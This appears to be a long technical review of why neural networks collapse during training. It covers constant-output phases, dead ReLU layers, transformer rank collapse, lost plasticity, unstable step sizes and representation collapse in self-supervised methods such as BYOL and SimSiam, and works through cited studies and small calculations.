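The last sign is that the distance between the network's outputs and the best constant shrinks almost to zero before training reaches the full solution. This is weak evidence if one averages the outputs over inputs before measuring the distance, because a perfectly trained network's average output also equals the mean target. However, the individual outputs do not depend on the input at this stage, which rules out the possibility that only their average matches the constant.

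The convolutional results held across ten random seeds. The distance also shrank for small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, for two digit classes of unequal size, and for celebrity faces with 40 attributes to predict. The phase appeared with both cross-entropy and squared error. In the unbalanced digit task, the best constant favours the larger class, so a network stopped early performs worse on the smaller class.

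Ten people learned a version of the hierarchical task over three daily sessions of about an hour. They saw a planet, pressed three buttons to choose the plants that belonged to it, and repeated the trial until they were right. Early on, their correct-rejection scores fell at the top level of the hierarchy, because they chose common plants for planets where those plants did not belong. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but made the same kind of errors. This error pattern is the only human evidence, and Rubruck and colleagues compare it with the networks only qualitatively. They also note that they cannot tell from it whether people have something like a bias term or respond to similarities between the planets.

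### The same phase without a bias

Convolutional networks moved towards the best constant output even when Rubruck and colleagues removed every bias, because some pixels in the images acted as input biases. A pixel that is bright in every picture gives the network an input that hardly changes from one example to the next. Digits overlap near the centre of the image, so they share many such pixels.

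To test this explanation, the researchers placed each digit class in a separate part of a larger image, so that images from different classes no longer overlapped. Bias-free networks trained on these images did not move towards the constant. In ordinary MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the face dataset, the strongest pattern of similarity between images was nearly the same for every image, as the explanation requires. Removing biases is therefore not enough to prevent the phase on ordinary images.

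### When accuracy rises, falls and recovers

*The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) describes a related event in networks that start from extremely small weights. One network had 8,192 hidden ReLUs, no biases, and initial weights about a ten-thousandth of their usual size. When it was trained on MNIST, its accuracy rose while the loss barely changed. Its accuracy then dropped, and recovered only as the loss began to fall. This happened in all five runs, each with a different seed. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on both training and test images fell back almost to chance before it recovered.

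During the early rise, the network's scores are nearly zero for every image. Its output is almost constant as measured by the variance ratio ρ, but the network already classifies many images correctly. Accuracy depends only on which score is highest, however small the margin. Multiplying all the scores by a large number would make the output vary strongly without changing any prediction.

To follow the drop, Gusev and colleagues recorded how evenly the predictions covered the classes. If p_c is the share of test images that the network assigns to class c, their measure of output diversity for C classes is

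1 ÷ (C Σ p_c²).

With ten classes, the measure is 1 if the network predicts all of them equally often, 0.2 if it divides its predictions between two, and 0.1 if it always predicts the same one. It fell almost to 0.1 at the bottom of the dip, when the network gave nearly every image the same label even though the scores still differed slightly. It then rose towards 1.

In a two-layer linear network, the drop in accuracy can be explained exactly. While the weights are tiny, the average strength of a mode with singular value s is proportional to sinh(2st). At very early times this is close to 2st, so the modes have the same proportions as in the full solution and the network ranks the classes correctly. Later, sinh(2st) grows exponentially and the strongest mode dominates. For modes with s = 1 and s = 0.5, the ratio of their strengths grows from 2.0 at time 0.1 to 148 at time 5. If the strongest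 mode cannot separate all the classes, accuracy falls until the other modes catch up.

Gusev and colleagues proved this sequence for very wide networks as the initial weights approach zero. In one task, where each input has a random label, accuracy approaches 100%, falls to zero and later returns to 100%. The proof assumes that the inputs have no dominant direction. For networks with ReLUs, the account remains a hypothesis supported by measurements such as output diversity.

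### Why an output bias removes the dip

Adding an output bias to the MNIST network removed both the early rise in accuracy and the pronounced dip, while adding a bias in the hidden layer left them largely intact. This may seem to contradict Rubruck and colleagues, who found that biases promote the constant phase, an output bias most strongly.

The two results are compatible because Rubruck and colleagues measured the sizes of the scores, while Gusev and colleagues measured which score was highest. An output bias quickly gives each class a score close to its frequency, about 0.1 on MNIST. At the learning rate in Gusev and colleagues' squared-error runs, the bias would get halfway there in about 69 of the 10,000 steps if the other weights contributed nothing. The tiny score differences between images, which would otherwise have given the right class the highest score, are then much smaller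 than the differences between the biases. The network therefore predicts the most common class for almost every image. The constant phase starts sooner, and the dip disappears because accuracy has no early peak to fall from.

A hidden bias cannot do this, because it affects the output only through weights that are still tiny. Rubruck and colleagues' analysis predicts the same difference between the two positions.

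The dip on MNIST may be another form of the constant phase. Gusev and colleagues did not subtract the average image from their data, and the strongest pattern in such images is nearly constant. A network dominated by that pattern would rank the classes in nearly the same order for every image, which would lower output diversity as they observed. This link is an inference from the two papers, not a result of either. One test would be to subtract the average image and the mean target before training, which should make the dip shallower if the inference is right.

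### Repetition in transformers

Transformers also go through a stage of monotonous output, but the repetition is within a single output sequence. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and return the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Within about 50 training steps, about 80% of the output numbers were the same as the next one. The cosine similarity between the network's representations at different output positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction).

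However, the network still used its input during the plateau to give the correct first number, which it only had to copy. Its representations were similar at different positions in the same sequence. Representation collapse requires them to be similar for different inputs, so high similarity within a sequence does not establish a constant output in the sense used so far.

The loss hardly fell between steps 50 and 150, but the network was changing. A transformer's attention layer sets how much each position draws on the others. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the numbers needed for each sum. This share rose steadily during the plateau, while repetition and similarity declined.

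Gopalani and Hu then intervened to test whether attention was the cause. Multiplying attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and limited the peak similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau longer and the repetition more persistent. When they copied the embeddings and attention weights from a finished run and retrained only the later layers, the plateau disappeared. Copying the finished weights of other parts did not remove it. In this small network, slow learning of attention prolongs the plateau, but they do not establish why attention is slow to learn or why the outputs repeat.

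The form of the repetition depends on the task. When the network had to compute running totals in which neighbouring outputs always differed, it still used only a few distinct numbers, and similarity reached 0.8. Large language models show related behaviour early in training. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to saved versions of four Pythia models (open language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights). Similarity between the representations of successive generated tokens (words or pieces of words) rose from 0.4–0.65 at initialisation to above 0.9 within a few training steps. For many questions, the models only repeated one token, such as a line break. This is closer to constant-output collapse, because different questions got the same answer. In OLMo-2 7B, another open model, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest saved version available, and about 0.43 at step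 600.

A plateau can also occur without repetition. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a model to fill in missing entries of a matrix. Before its loss dropped, the model copied the masked matrix it received, so its output changed with every input.

### A plateau next to a trap

*A ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with a plateau close to a constant output that training cannot leave. A recurrent network, which updates an internal state at every moment, must output 0 for a delay T and then 1 for the same length of time. The task has no varying input, so "constant" here means the same output at every moment.

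Their simplest model has one state variable x, which starts at zero and obeys dx/dt = x² + r, and training adjusts only r. For positive r, x reaches infinity at time π/(2√r), and in the idealised version the output then switches from 0 to 1. The correct value of r for a delay of T is therefore r* = π²/(4T²). If the delay is long, r* is tiny and x stays near zero for most of the delay, as if it had a resting point there. This near-resting point is called a ghost. It slows the network's state while the task runs, whereas a saddle point of the loss slows changes in the weights during training.

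Training started with r at ten times r*, so the output switched too early. The loss stayed on a plateau, then dropped abruptly after about 1,500 epochs as r approached r*. If r instead falls below r*/4, the output doesn't switch until after the task ends at time 2T. The output is then 0 throughout the task, and the squared-error loss stays at T under small changes in r. The best constant output, 0.5, has a lower loss of T/2.

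Whether training succeeds depends on the learning rate. Above 3π⁴/(32T⁵), a step from near the solution can jump over the whole useful range and land where the gradient is zero. For T = 100, this threshold is 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and learning failed in simulations at rates of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and above.

Dinc and colleagues then trained 100 recurrent networks of 100 units each at a fairly high learning rate. In 54 of them, accuracy stayed at or below 0.5 for the last 50 of 6,000 epochs, which the researchers took as the sign of this trap. These networks used a steep sigmoid to turn the internal state into an output. The sigmoid is almost flat far from its midpoint, so small changes in the weights did not affect the output. Making the sigmoid less steep restored a usable gradient, and further training allowed the networks to recover.

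### How a passing phase differs from a lasting collapse

A constant phase passes if some part of the network that depends on the input is growing and becomes large enough before training ends. In the two-image example, the difference mode is 3% learned at time 8, but it has grown 53-fold since time 4. At that rate, it would be half learned at time 10.9, and it actually reaches that point at time 11.5.

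Such a forecast works only if growth is roughly exponential. The predicted time may be too late for attention layers, where growth can speed up, and the forecast fails if strong weight decay or gradient noise shrinks the part that depends on the input. In the trap that Dinc and colleagues found, the gradient is practically zero and nothing grows, so recovery requires a change to the network or its training settings.

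The output's distance from the best constant is a weaker guide, because a network passing near that constant in ordinary training can have exactly the same output and loss as one held there by weight decay. A network that leaves the phase can also collapse later in the run. Of Dinc and colleagues' 100 networks, 74 learned the task at some point and 54 ended in the trap, so at least 28 had learned the task before ending there.

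## Dead units, lost rank and oversized steps

The recurrent networks that Dinc and colleagues studied got stuck where a steep sigmoid was almost flat and passed on almost no gradient. A ReLU is exactly flat for negative inputs, so a ReLU network can lose its gradient entirely. A transformer can lose the part of its gradient that adjusts attention if its internal representations become too similar.

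### How a layer dies

Let z = w·x + b be a ReLU unit's pre-activation, and let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output. The gradient for w is δx when an input makes z positive and zero when it makes z negative, because in the negative case a small change in w leaves the output at zero. A unit that outputs zero for only some inputs still learns from the others. If it outputs zero for every input, it is dead. Its gradient is then zero on every example, so neither the average gradient nor the noise from random batches moves its weights.

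A single large step can kill a ReLU unit. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x + b) for inputs between −1.73 and 1.73, with b = 0.5 and a gradient of 3 for b. A learning rate of 0.1 moves b to 0.2, and the unit stays active for more than half of the inputs. A learning rate of 1 moves b to −2.5, so the pre-activation is at most −0.77 and the unit is dead.

A dead unit above the first layer may revive, because the layers below it can keep learning through other units and so change its inputs. This cannot happen if the whole layer is dead. The gradients for all earlier layers pass through the dead layer, so they are zero and the layer's inputs never change. The later layers receive a vector of zeros for every input and can learn only which constant to output.

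In *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) proved that a ReLU network with a dead hidden layer, trained with a gradient-based optimiser, learns to output the mean target under squared error and the median under absolute error. They also proved that if a ReLU network's weights come from a continuous random distribution and its output is constant, then with probability 1 it has a dead hidden layer. This second result doesn't cover weights that weight decay or gradient noise has pulled to zero, so a constant output can still have other causes.

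### Deep and narrow networks

Lu and colleagues trained ten-layer networks with two units per hidden layer to compute |x|, using inputs spread evenly between −√3 and √3. One hidden layer of two units is enough to represent this function, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Yet about 90% of runs collapsed to the mean of |x|, which is 0.87 and gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The result was similar for three initialisation methods and eight optimisers, including Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent. In most collapsed runs, the last bias equalled the mean and the earlier layers together output zero.

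Many of these networks were probably dead before the first training step. Initialisation methods usually draw weights from a distribution that is symmetric about zero and set the biases to zero. For a fixed non-zero input, each pre-activation is then as likely to be negative as positive, so both units in a layer output zero with probability 1/4. Once that happens, every later layer also outputs zero. The last of the ten layers has no ReLU, which leaves nine where the signal can die. It survives all nine with probability (3/4)⁹ = 0.075, so the network outputs zero for that input with probability

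1 − (1 − 1/4)⁹ = 0.925.

For a hidden width of N, the 1/4 becomes (1/2)ᴺ. The table's last column gives the largest number of ReLU layers that keeps the probability below 10%.

| Hidden width | Probability of zero output, ten-layer network | ReLU layers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | none |
| 4 | 44% | 1 |
| 8 | 3.5% | 26 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 107 |
| 20 | 0.0009% | about 110,000 |

These probabilities are for a single input, whereas collapse requires the same output for every input. A network that is dead for all inputs is dead for any one of them, so these probabilities are upper bounds on the chance that a network starts out collapsed.

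Lu and colleagues also derived the exact probabilities for width 2 and a one-dimensional input. With zero biases, the network is linear on each side of x = 0, so they only had to track which units are active for positive inputs and which for negative ones. Over nine ReLU layers, their layer-to-layer probabilities imply that 87.4% of networks start dead on both sides, 10.2% on one side only, and 2.4% on neither. If a network is dead on one side, a fixed input falls on that side half the time, so the probability that a network is dead at that input is 87.4% plus half of 10.2%, which gives the 92.5% in the table.

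The half-dead networks probably explain a milder failure in a small share of runs, where the network fitted the target on part of the input range and returned the average target on the rest. If a network computes |x| correctly for positive inputs and returns 0.87 for negative ones, its variance ratio ρ is 0.5. This is far from zero, even though the output is constant over half the range.

### Preventing dead layers

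Width is the simplest protection, since each extra unit per layer roughly halves the risk. Choosing initial weights carefully helps much less. He initialisation, a common method for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. This keeps the average squared size of the signal the same from layer to layer, but that average includes networks in which the signal has died. If the signal dies in 92.5% of networks, its squared size in the remaining 7.5% must average about 13 times the overall average.

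Lu and colleagues found in simulations that orthogonal initialisation, which starts each layer from a random matrix with perpendicular rows or columns, only slightly reduced the probability of collapse. They concluded that it does not solve the problem.

Batch normalisation prevented the collapse. It subtracts each unit's average pre-activation over the batch before applying the ReLU, so some examples are above zero unless all of them give the same value. Replacing the ReLU with SELU, an activation function that does not flatten negative values to zero, also worked. Weight normalisation failed because it only rewrites each weight vector as a length and a direction, which does not change the sign of any pre-activation. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, also failed, because it adds zeros to a network that already has too many.

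These tests used functions of one or two variables and very narrow networks. Layers in current networks are often hundreds or thousands of units wide, so the chance that a whole layer starts out dead is negligible. The calculation covers only initialization, and training could still kill units later, for instance through a step that is too large.

### When all tokens look alike

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, let signals bypass a dead layer. Transformers also need them to preserve the differences between tokens. Each attention layer gives every token a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens, and repeating this over many layers makes the tokens more alike. Skip connections counteract this by carrying each token's own representation forward.

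Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, deliberately weakened the skip connection in language models with 12 or 24 blocks and about 9 or 11 million weights. (A block is an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network.) They multiplied the connection by a factor α, which stayed at 1 for the first 1,500 steps and then fell to 0.02 by step 3,000. The tokens' representations lined up along a single direction, which is called rank collapse. The researchers measured this with the stable rank, which is 1 if the representations vary along only one direction and was nearly 8 in the last block of healthy networks. They counted a network as collapsed if the stable rank was below 1.5.

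The loss suggests that these networks' outputs were almost constant, which similarity within one text does not establish. Their loss was 7.55–7.63, close to the 7.64 of a model that always outputs the tokens' overall frequencies, the best constant output for next-token prediction.

The query and key weights receive zero gradient when every position contributes the same vector. Attention gives position j a share aⱼ and returns Σ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the vector that position j contributes and the shares sum to 1. If every vⱼ is the same vector v, the result is v whatever the shares are. The query and key weights determine only the shares, so changing them does not affect the loss.

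In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the gradient for these weights was below 0.000001 in every block, compared with 0.03–0.05 in healthy networks. Hofmann and Mäder trained all 18 for another 4,000 steps without treatment, and none recovered its rank.

### Why added losses did not reopen the networks

Hofmann and Mäder tried to restore lost rank partway through training by adding a loss term that favours diverse token representations. The gradient of one such term faded as the stable rank approached 1, while the gradient of another, called the hinge, stayed equally strong. Neither restored the rank of any network, nor did a third term based on the cosine similarity between tokens.

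The hinge failed, but not because it was too weak. Its gradient over all the weights was about 9% as large as the main loss's and 28 times as large as the fading term's. At four times the strength, it reached 31% of the main loss's gradient. The researchers also exempted the added gradients from clipping, a cap on the size of each update, and raised the hinge to ten times its original strength. None of these 32 runs recovered either.

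The hinge's gradient was too weak in the later blocks of the 12-block networks. It was 0.34 at the attention weights of the first block but only 0.0006 at those of the last. A block can restore diversity only from differences still present in its input, and the later blocks' inputs had almost none. By the end of training, the hinge had raised the stable rank to 8–9 in the first block, but it was only 1.6–2.7 in the middle one because the blocks between them had averaged the differences away again.

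An added loss may still be able to repair a collapsed network. In other work, Hofmann and Mäder found that a loss term with a steady push repaired a related failure of attention. They did not measure how much of the gradient reached each block in that work, so they could not confirm that this explains the difference.

### What the skip connection restored

Setting α back to 1 immediately increased the gradient for the query and key weights by a factor of at least ten million, without changing any weights. When Hofmann and Mäder raised α gradually instead, all 18 networks eventually recovered their rank.

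As α decreased, the networks began to collapse at 0.02–0.03, but when it was gradually raised again, most did not recover until it was close to 1. Part of this difference could be due to the time that passed during the gradual increase, so the researchers also tried raising α straight to a fixed value. In the first set of eight networks, two recovered at 0.1, seven at 0.3 and all eight at 0.6. When α was decreasing, every network had still been healthy at 0.1.

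Delaying the jump in α made recovery harder. Of ten 24-block networks, eight recovered when α jumped to 0.3 straight away, but none did after a delay of 500 steps or more. Among the 12-block networks that recovered after a delay, those that had been collapsed longer took longer to recover. The pattern of attention stayed the same during the delay, and the researchers did not find out what changed.

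All 42 networks that regained rank after the researchers restored the skip connection still had a loss 0.21–0.56 higher than healthy networks at the same step. A run can pass a test based on rank while its predictions are still worse than a healthy network's. Some of the difference in loss may reflect lost training time.

Healthy networks can fail the same test early in training. The stable rank fell below the collapse threshold in 24 of 26 control networks, always within the first 160 steps, and recovered without intervention by step 550. The constant phase that Rubruck and colleagues described also passes during ordinary training. Hofmann and Mäder waited until step 1,500 to weaken the skip connection, to avoid confusing this early dip with collapse caused by the weakening.

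An α of 0.02 is far from normal practice, and raising it to just 0.03 let all the 12-block networks keep their rank. With the skip connection intact, neither very strong weight decay nor initial weights up to 16 times their usual size produced a lasting collapse. The experiments explain why a collapsed transformer stays collapsed, but they give little reason to expect a transformer with ordinary skip connections to collapse this way.

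### Lost plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning while it still performs well on what it has learned. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, describe a network as having lost plasticity if, after some training, it can no longer learn new information as well as a freshly initialised network of the same design. Such a network need not give a constant output, but dead units and declining rank are common symptoms. A network with a dead layer is an extreme case, because if its training data change, it can learn only the new mean or median.

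Joudaki and colleagues proved that frozen and cloned units trap gradient descent regardless of the data. Frozen units include dead ReLUs and other units on a flat part of their activation function. Cloned units always have the same output and receive the same error signal, so their updates never separate them. Their individual weights may differ as long as certain sums of incoming and outgoing weights agree, so comparing weights one by one may not reveal them.

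To test the theory, the researchers widened trained networks by duplicating their units, then continued training. The fully connected networks stayed in the cloned state under standard gradient descent, and cloned networks did not escape it with Adam either. Adding random noise to the gradients let the clones separate. A single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start the separation, although vision transformers did not move far from the cloned state. Dropout also worked, because it switches off different clones at different steps. Dropout can break a symmetry between active units, but this symmetry is not the problem in a dead layer.

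Joudaki and colleagues argue that successful training leads networks towards these traps. Compressing representations into fewer dimensions, as in neural collapse, can improve performance on the current task but leaves less variety for learning the next. An earlier version of the paper (2025) cites a 2024 study by Dohare and colleagues, in which standard networks trained on long sequences of tasks lost plasticity until they did about as well as linear networks. Dohare and colleagues propose continually adding diversity during training, since gradient descent uses up the variety of the random initial weights without replacing it.

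### Steps beyond the stability limit

Oversized steps can disrupt a network whose gradients are working. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent at learning rate η replaces w with (1 − ηh)w. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires

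h < 2/η.

When the curvature is above this limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. With a curvature of 16, each step multiplies the error by −0.6, so the error changes sign but shrinks. With a curvature of 22, each step multiplies it by −1.2, and after 20 steps the error is 38 times as large. In a real network, this growth moves the weights into a region with a different curvature, where training may become stable again.

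Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, recorded about 46,000 collapses of this kind in 512 five-layer ReLU networks trained to add two numbers modulo 113. At each of 200,000 steps, the optimiser used the gradient over all the training examples and added random noise to the update. In each collapse, training accuracy fell from 100% to about 20%, then recovered within a few hundred steps. Each network collapsed once every 1,700–3,000 steps.

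To look for the cause, Lee measured the largest curvature every 20 steps over a stretch of 5,000 steps in 508 of the networks. While accuracy was at least 99%, the median was 16.4, and only 2.5% of measurements exceeded the limit of 20. But the curvature exceeded 20 in the 60 steps before 733 of the 946 collapses in that stretch, or 77%. A window of that length contains three or four measurements, so by chance at most about 10% of windows would include one above 20.

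Instability is strongly associated with collapse, but the added noise must also help to trigger it, because collapses were about ten times rarer without the noise. Another 512 networks, trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, never collapsed unless Lee deliberately disturbed their weights. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size, because those networks also had different initial weights and no added noise.

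The networks' accuracy suggests that these were not collapses to a constant output. With 113 possible answers, a constant guess would be right about 0.9% of the time, so a network with 20% accuracy still uses its input. The networks also recovered without help. An oversized step is more dangerous if it lands where the gradient is zero, as in the ReLU example above.

To test larger steps directly, Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 updates in healthy 24-block transformers with intact skip connections. The stable rank fell below the collapse threshold within ten updates, but the query and key weights still received a usable gradient. All eight networks recovered their rank within 4,000 steps of normal training. When the learning rate was multiplied by 32 instead, none of the eight recovered within 4,000 steps, although their rank was rising.

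The networks that recovered still finished with a loss 0.86–1.04 above that of copies trained at the normal rate throughout. Returning to a checkpoint from before the burst would have discarded only 200 steps of training. In these tests, the size of the gradient at the query and key weights did not predict how soon each network would recover, but the excess loss did. Measuring which weights the gradient reaches can still help identify the type of collapse.

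Lowering the learning rate raises the stability limit on curvature. Halving the rate from 0.1 to 0.05, for example, raises the limit from 20 to 40. But this may help only temporarily, because gradient descent on the full dataset tends to increase the curvature until it reaches the limit.

### Constant outputs with working gradients

A deep network can become constant without losing its gradients, even while all its layers are learning. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) showed this by training networks to reproduce their input, with a single image of the digit 7 as the training data. A network can fit this example perfectly by copying whatever image it receives or by always drawing the same 7. Both solutions have zero training loss, so only other images can distinguish them.

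The outcome depended on the architecture. Shallow fully connected networks learned neither solution and produced something like random noise for unfamiliar images. For a network with one layer and no hidden units, Zhang and colleagues derived the output exactly:

f(x) = x_∥ + R x_⊥,

where x_∥ is the part of the input that points in the same direction as the training image, x_⊥ is the rest, and R is the matrix of initial weights. Training affects only how the network treats x_∥, so an image with nothing in common with the 7 produces pure noise from the initial weights. Deeper networks tended to return the 7 for every input. Convolutional networks with up to five layers learned to copy fairly accurately, while those with 20 layers drew a 7 whatever they received.

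To test whether vanishing gradients were responsible, the researchers compared each layer's weights before and after training. In a fully connected ReLU network with 11 hidden layers, the lower five layers had barely changed, as the explanation predicts. But a network with only three hidden layers also tended towards a constant, even though all its layers had changed. Even in the 20-layer convolutional network, the lower layers had changed noticeably. Deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs that could die, also tended towards the constant.

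The change in weights is an indirect measure of learning, since a layer's weights can change without the layer learning anything useful about its input. But the change does rule out a complete loss of gradient in these networks, so a constant output alone is not enough to show that the gradient has vanished.

The signal may instead have been lost on its way forward. In an untrained 20-layer convolutional network, the random filters blurred the images so much that a simple classifier could not use the representations beyond the sixth layer. Training recovered some of this information in networks of moderate depth, but in the 20-layer network the upper layers learned to draw a 7 from scratch. They apparently used the edges of the image as a guide, since a convolutional filter otherwise treats every position alike. The upper ten layers alone began to draw a 7 when the researchers fed other images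 directly into them.

Remedies for dead units do not address this problem. The 20-layer network still ignored its input when every layer was about ten times as wide. More training data did help. With 60,000 training digits instead of one, no single constant could fit every target, and a 20-layer convolutional network learned to copy images reasonably well, including many that were not digits.

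## Objectives that a constant representation can satisfy

Some training objectives have no fixed targets because the network produces the targets itself. The network can then lower its loss by making the targets easier to predict, and constant targets are the easiest. A constant output fails when the targets are fixed and differ from each other, as when a network must reproduce 60,000 different images of digits.

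The best-studied case is self-supervised learning from images, which trains an encoder without labels. Software makes two altered copies of each photograph, called views, for example by cropping it in two places and shifting the colours. Training brings the encoder's representations of the two views closer together, so that they keep what the views share. To evaluate the encoder, researchers usually freeze it and train a linear classifier on its representations, using labels. The accuracies below come from such classifiers unless stated otherwise.

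### Why a constant is a perfect solution

Let z₁ and z₂ be the representations of two views of an image, and let h be a small extra network called the predictor. A common loss is the negative cosine similarity, −cos(h(z₁), z₂), which can't fall below −1 because a cosine never exceeds 1. If the encoder returns the same non-zero vector c for every image, and h(c) points in the same direction as c, then every cosine is 1 and the loss reaches its minimum.

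Stop-gradient treats z₂ as fixed when the software computes gradients. This changes the gradient but not the value of the loss, so the constant is still a global minimum, as *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* points out. The constant is also a stationary point with or without stop-gradient, because no change to h(z₁) or z₂ could lower the loss. Any protection against collapse must therefore come from the path that training takes.

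Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed how much the optimization path affects the result. They trained SimSiam, which uses a predictor and stop-gradient, on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The encoder, a 50-layer ResNet-50, reached 67.7% accuracy. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to −1 and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance.

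Chance accuracy alone would not show collapse, since a diverging run can also produce it. Chen and He therefore scaled each representation to length 1 and measured the standard deviation of each of its 2,048 coordinates across images. The standard deviation was zero without stop-gradient, but with it was close to 1/√2048, or 0.022, the value for vectors that point in random directions.

### How BYOL and SimSiam train

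SimSiam simplifies an earlier method called BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020). They started from an experiment with an untrained network, whose representations gave 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet. A second network, trained only to predict those representations, reached 18.8%. The random targets could not collapse because they were fixed, and predicting them produced better representations. BYOL repeats this improvement continuously with two networks, an online network that learns by gradient descent and a target network that slowly follows it.

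1. The online encoder computes a representation of one view, and the predictor turns it into a guess at the target's representation of the other view.
2. The target network computes its own representation of that other view.
3. The optimiser adjusts the online encoder and the predictor to bring the guess closer to the target, which it treats as fixed. The same calculation also runs with the views swapped.
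4. The target's weights move slightly towards the online encoder's, at first by 0.4% of the difference between them.

SimSiam leaves out the last step and computes the target with the current encoder.

The predictor, h, is as important as the stop-gradient. SimSiam's accuracy also fell to 0.1% when Chen and He removed h, because the stop-gradient then only halves the size of the step. Without h, the two halves of the loss are −½cos(z₁, z₂) with z₂ fixed and −½cos(z₂, z₁) with z₁ fixed, and their gradients add up to half the gradient of −cos(z₁, z₂) with nothing fixed.

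The predictor must also be trained. With its weights frozen at random values, accuracy was only 1.5%, but the loss stayed high, so this was not a collapse. SimSiam does not need batch normalisation to avoid collapse, although some researchers had credited it with that role. When Chen and He removed batch normalisation from the projection layers and the predictor, accuracy dropped to 34.6% but the model did not collapse.

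### A model with two numbers

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explained these results with a linear network. In the simplest version, an image is one number x with mean 0 and variance 1, and each view adds independent noise of variance n. The encoder multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The loss is

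½(pwx₁ − wx₂)²,

where x₁ and x₂ are the views. There is no bias, so the representation is constant only when w = 0.

With stop-gradient on the term wx₂, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = pw[1 − (1 + n)p] and dp/dt = αw²[1 − (1 + n)p],

where α is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's. The best predictor is p = 1/(1 + n), which is below 1 because a noisy view predicts another noisy view imperfectly. While p is positive but smaller than this, w grows. The guess pwx₁ is then too small, and since the target is fixed, the encoder can only reduce the error by increasing its own output. The target uses the same encoder, so it grows too.

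Without stop-gradient, the equation for the encoder becomes

dw/dt = −w[n(1 + p²) + (1 − p)²].

The bracket is positive for every p if the views contain any noise, so w always shrinks. At n = 1 it shrinks at a rate of at least 1.5, so it halves in at most 0.46 time units. Training can now change both sides of the comparison, and the easiest way to make two noisy numbers agree is to make both small. Removing the predictor while keeping the stop-gradient is equivalent to setting p = 1, which gives dw/dt = −nw, so the representation collapses again.

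To avoid collapse, the gradient must also flow through the branch with the predictor. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a mirrored version of SimSiam, in which the encoder learned only through the branch without the predictor. It collapsed to 1% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for the ordinary version in the same experiments. The two-number model gives the same result, since the mirrored version has dw/dt = −w(1 + n − p), which shrinks w for any p below 1 + n.

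### Weight decay and predictor speed

Weight decay of strength k on w and p has both a helpful and a harmful effect. It helps by making w² − p²/α shrink as e^(−2kt), so the size of the encoder weight w eventually depends only on the size of the predictor weight p and not on the random initialisation. The encoder then also learns whatever the predictor learns. On STL-10, a smaller image dataset, Tian and colleagues obtained 74.5% accuracy with weight decay and 70.6% without it.

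The harmful effect appears once w² = p²/α, because p then obeys

dp/dt = p²[1 − (1 + n)p] − kp.

Near zero, the decay term kp is larger than the learning term p², so any positive weight decay makes the constant solution a local minimum, as in linear networks with two or more hidden layers. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the starting value below which p collapses and the value at which it otherwise settles. For n = 1, these two values are as follows.

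| Weight decay k | p collapses if it starts below | Otherwise p settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| above 0.125 | any value | no other resting point |

In general, collapse is unavoidable when the weight decay k exceeds 1/[4(1 + n)]. Stronger alterations to the images increase n, so collapse becomes unavoidable at a lower weight decay.

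A fast predictor makes collapse less likely. Without weight decay, w² − p²/α stays constant during training. Suppose n = 1 and training starts with w² = 0.1 and a predictor of the wrong sign, p = −0.5. The encoder shrinks as long as p is negative. If α = 1, then w² − p² = −0.15, so w reaches zero while p is still negative, and the representation collapses. If α = 4, w² is still 0.0375 when p reaches zero, and the encoder recovers.

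A predictor can also learn so fast that it reaches its optimum before the encoder has learned much. As p rises from zero to its best value of 0.5, w² grows by only 0.25/α, which is 0.25 at α = 1 and 0.0025 at α = 100.

This conflicts with Grill and colleagues' explanation of BYOL. They argued that with a perfect predictor, the loss equals the variance of the target that remains once the online representation is known. A constant representation explains none of the target's variance, so training should move away from it. They also suggested that the slow target helps mainly by keeping the predictor close to perfect. But when Tian and colleagues computed the best linear predictor directly for every batch, accuracy on STL-10 was only about 40%, compared with 74–75% when the predictor was trained by gradient descent.

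A drawback of the slow target is that it can lower the highest tolerable weight decay. If the target is τ times as large as the online encoder, the limit becomes τ²/[4(1 + n)], so a target half the encoder's size cuts the limit to a quarter. The benefit is that the predictor starts with a small target that grows with the representation. Tian and colleagues found that this mattered most for predictors with a symmetric weight matrix, which reached 75.1% with the slow target and 36.6% without it. Ordinary linear predictors reached 74.5% with it and 72.9% without it.

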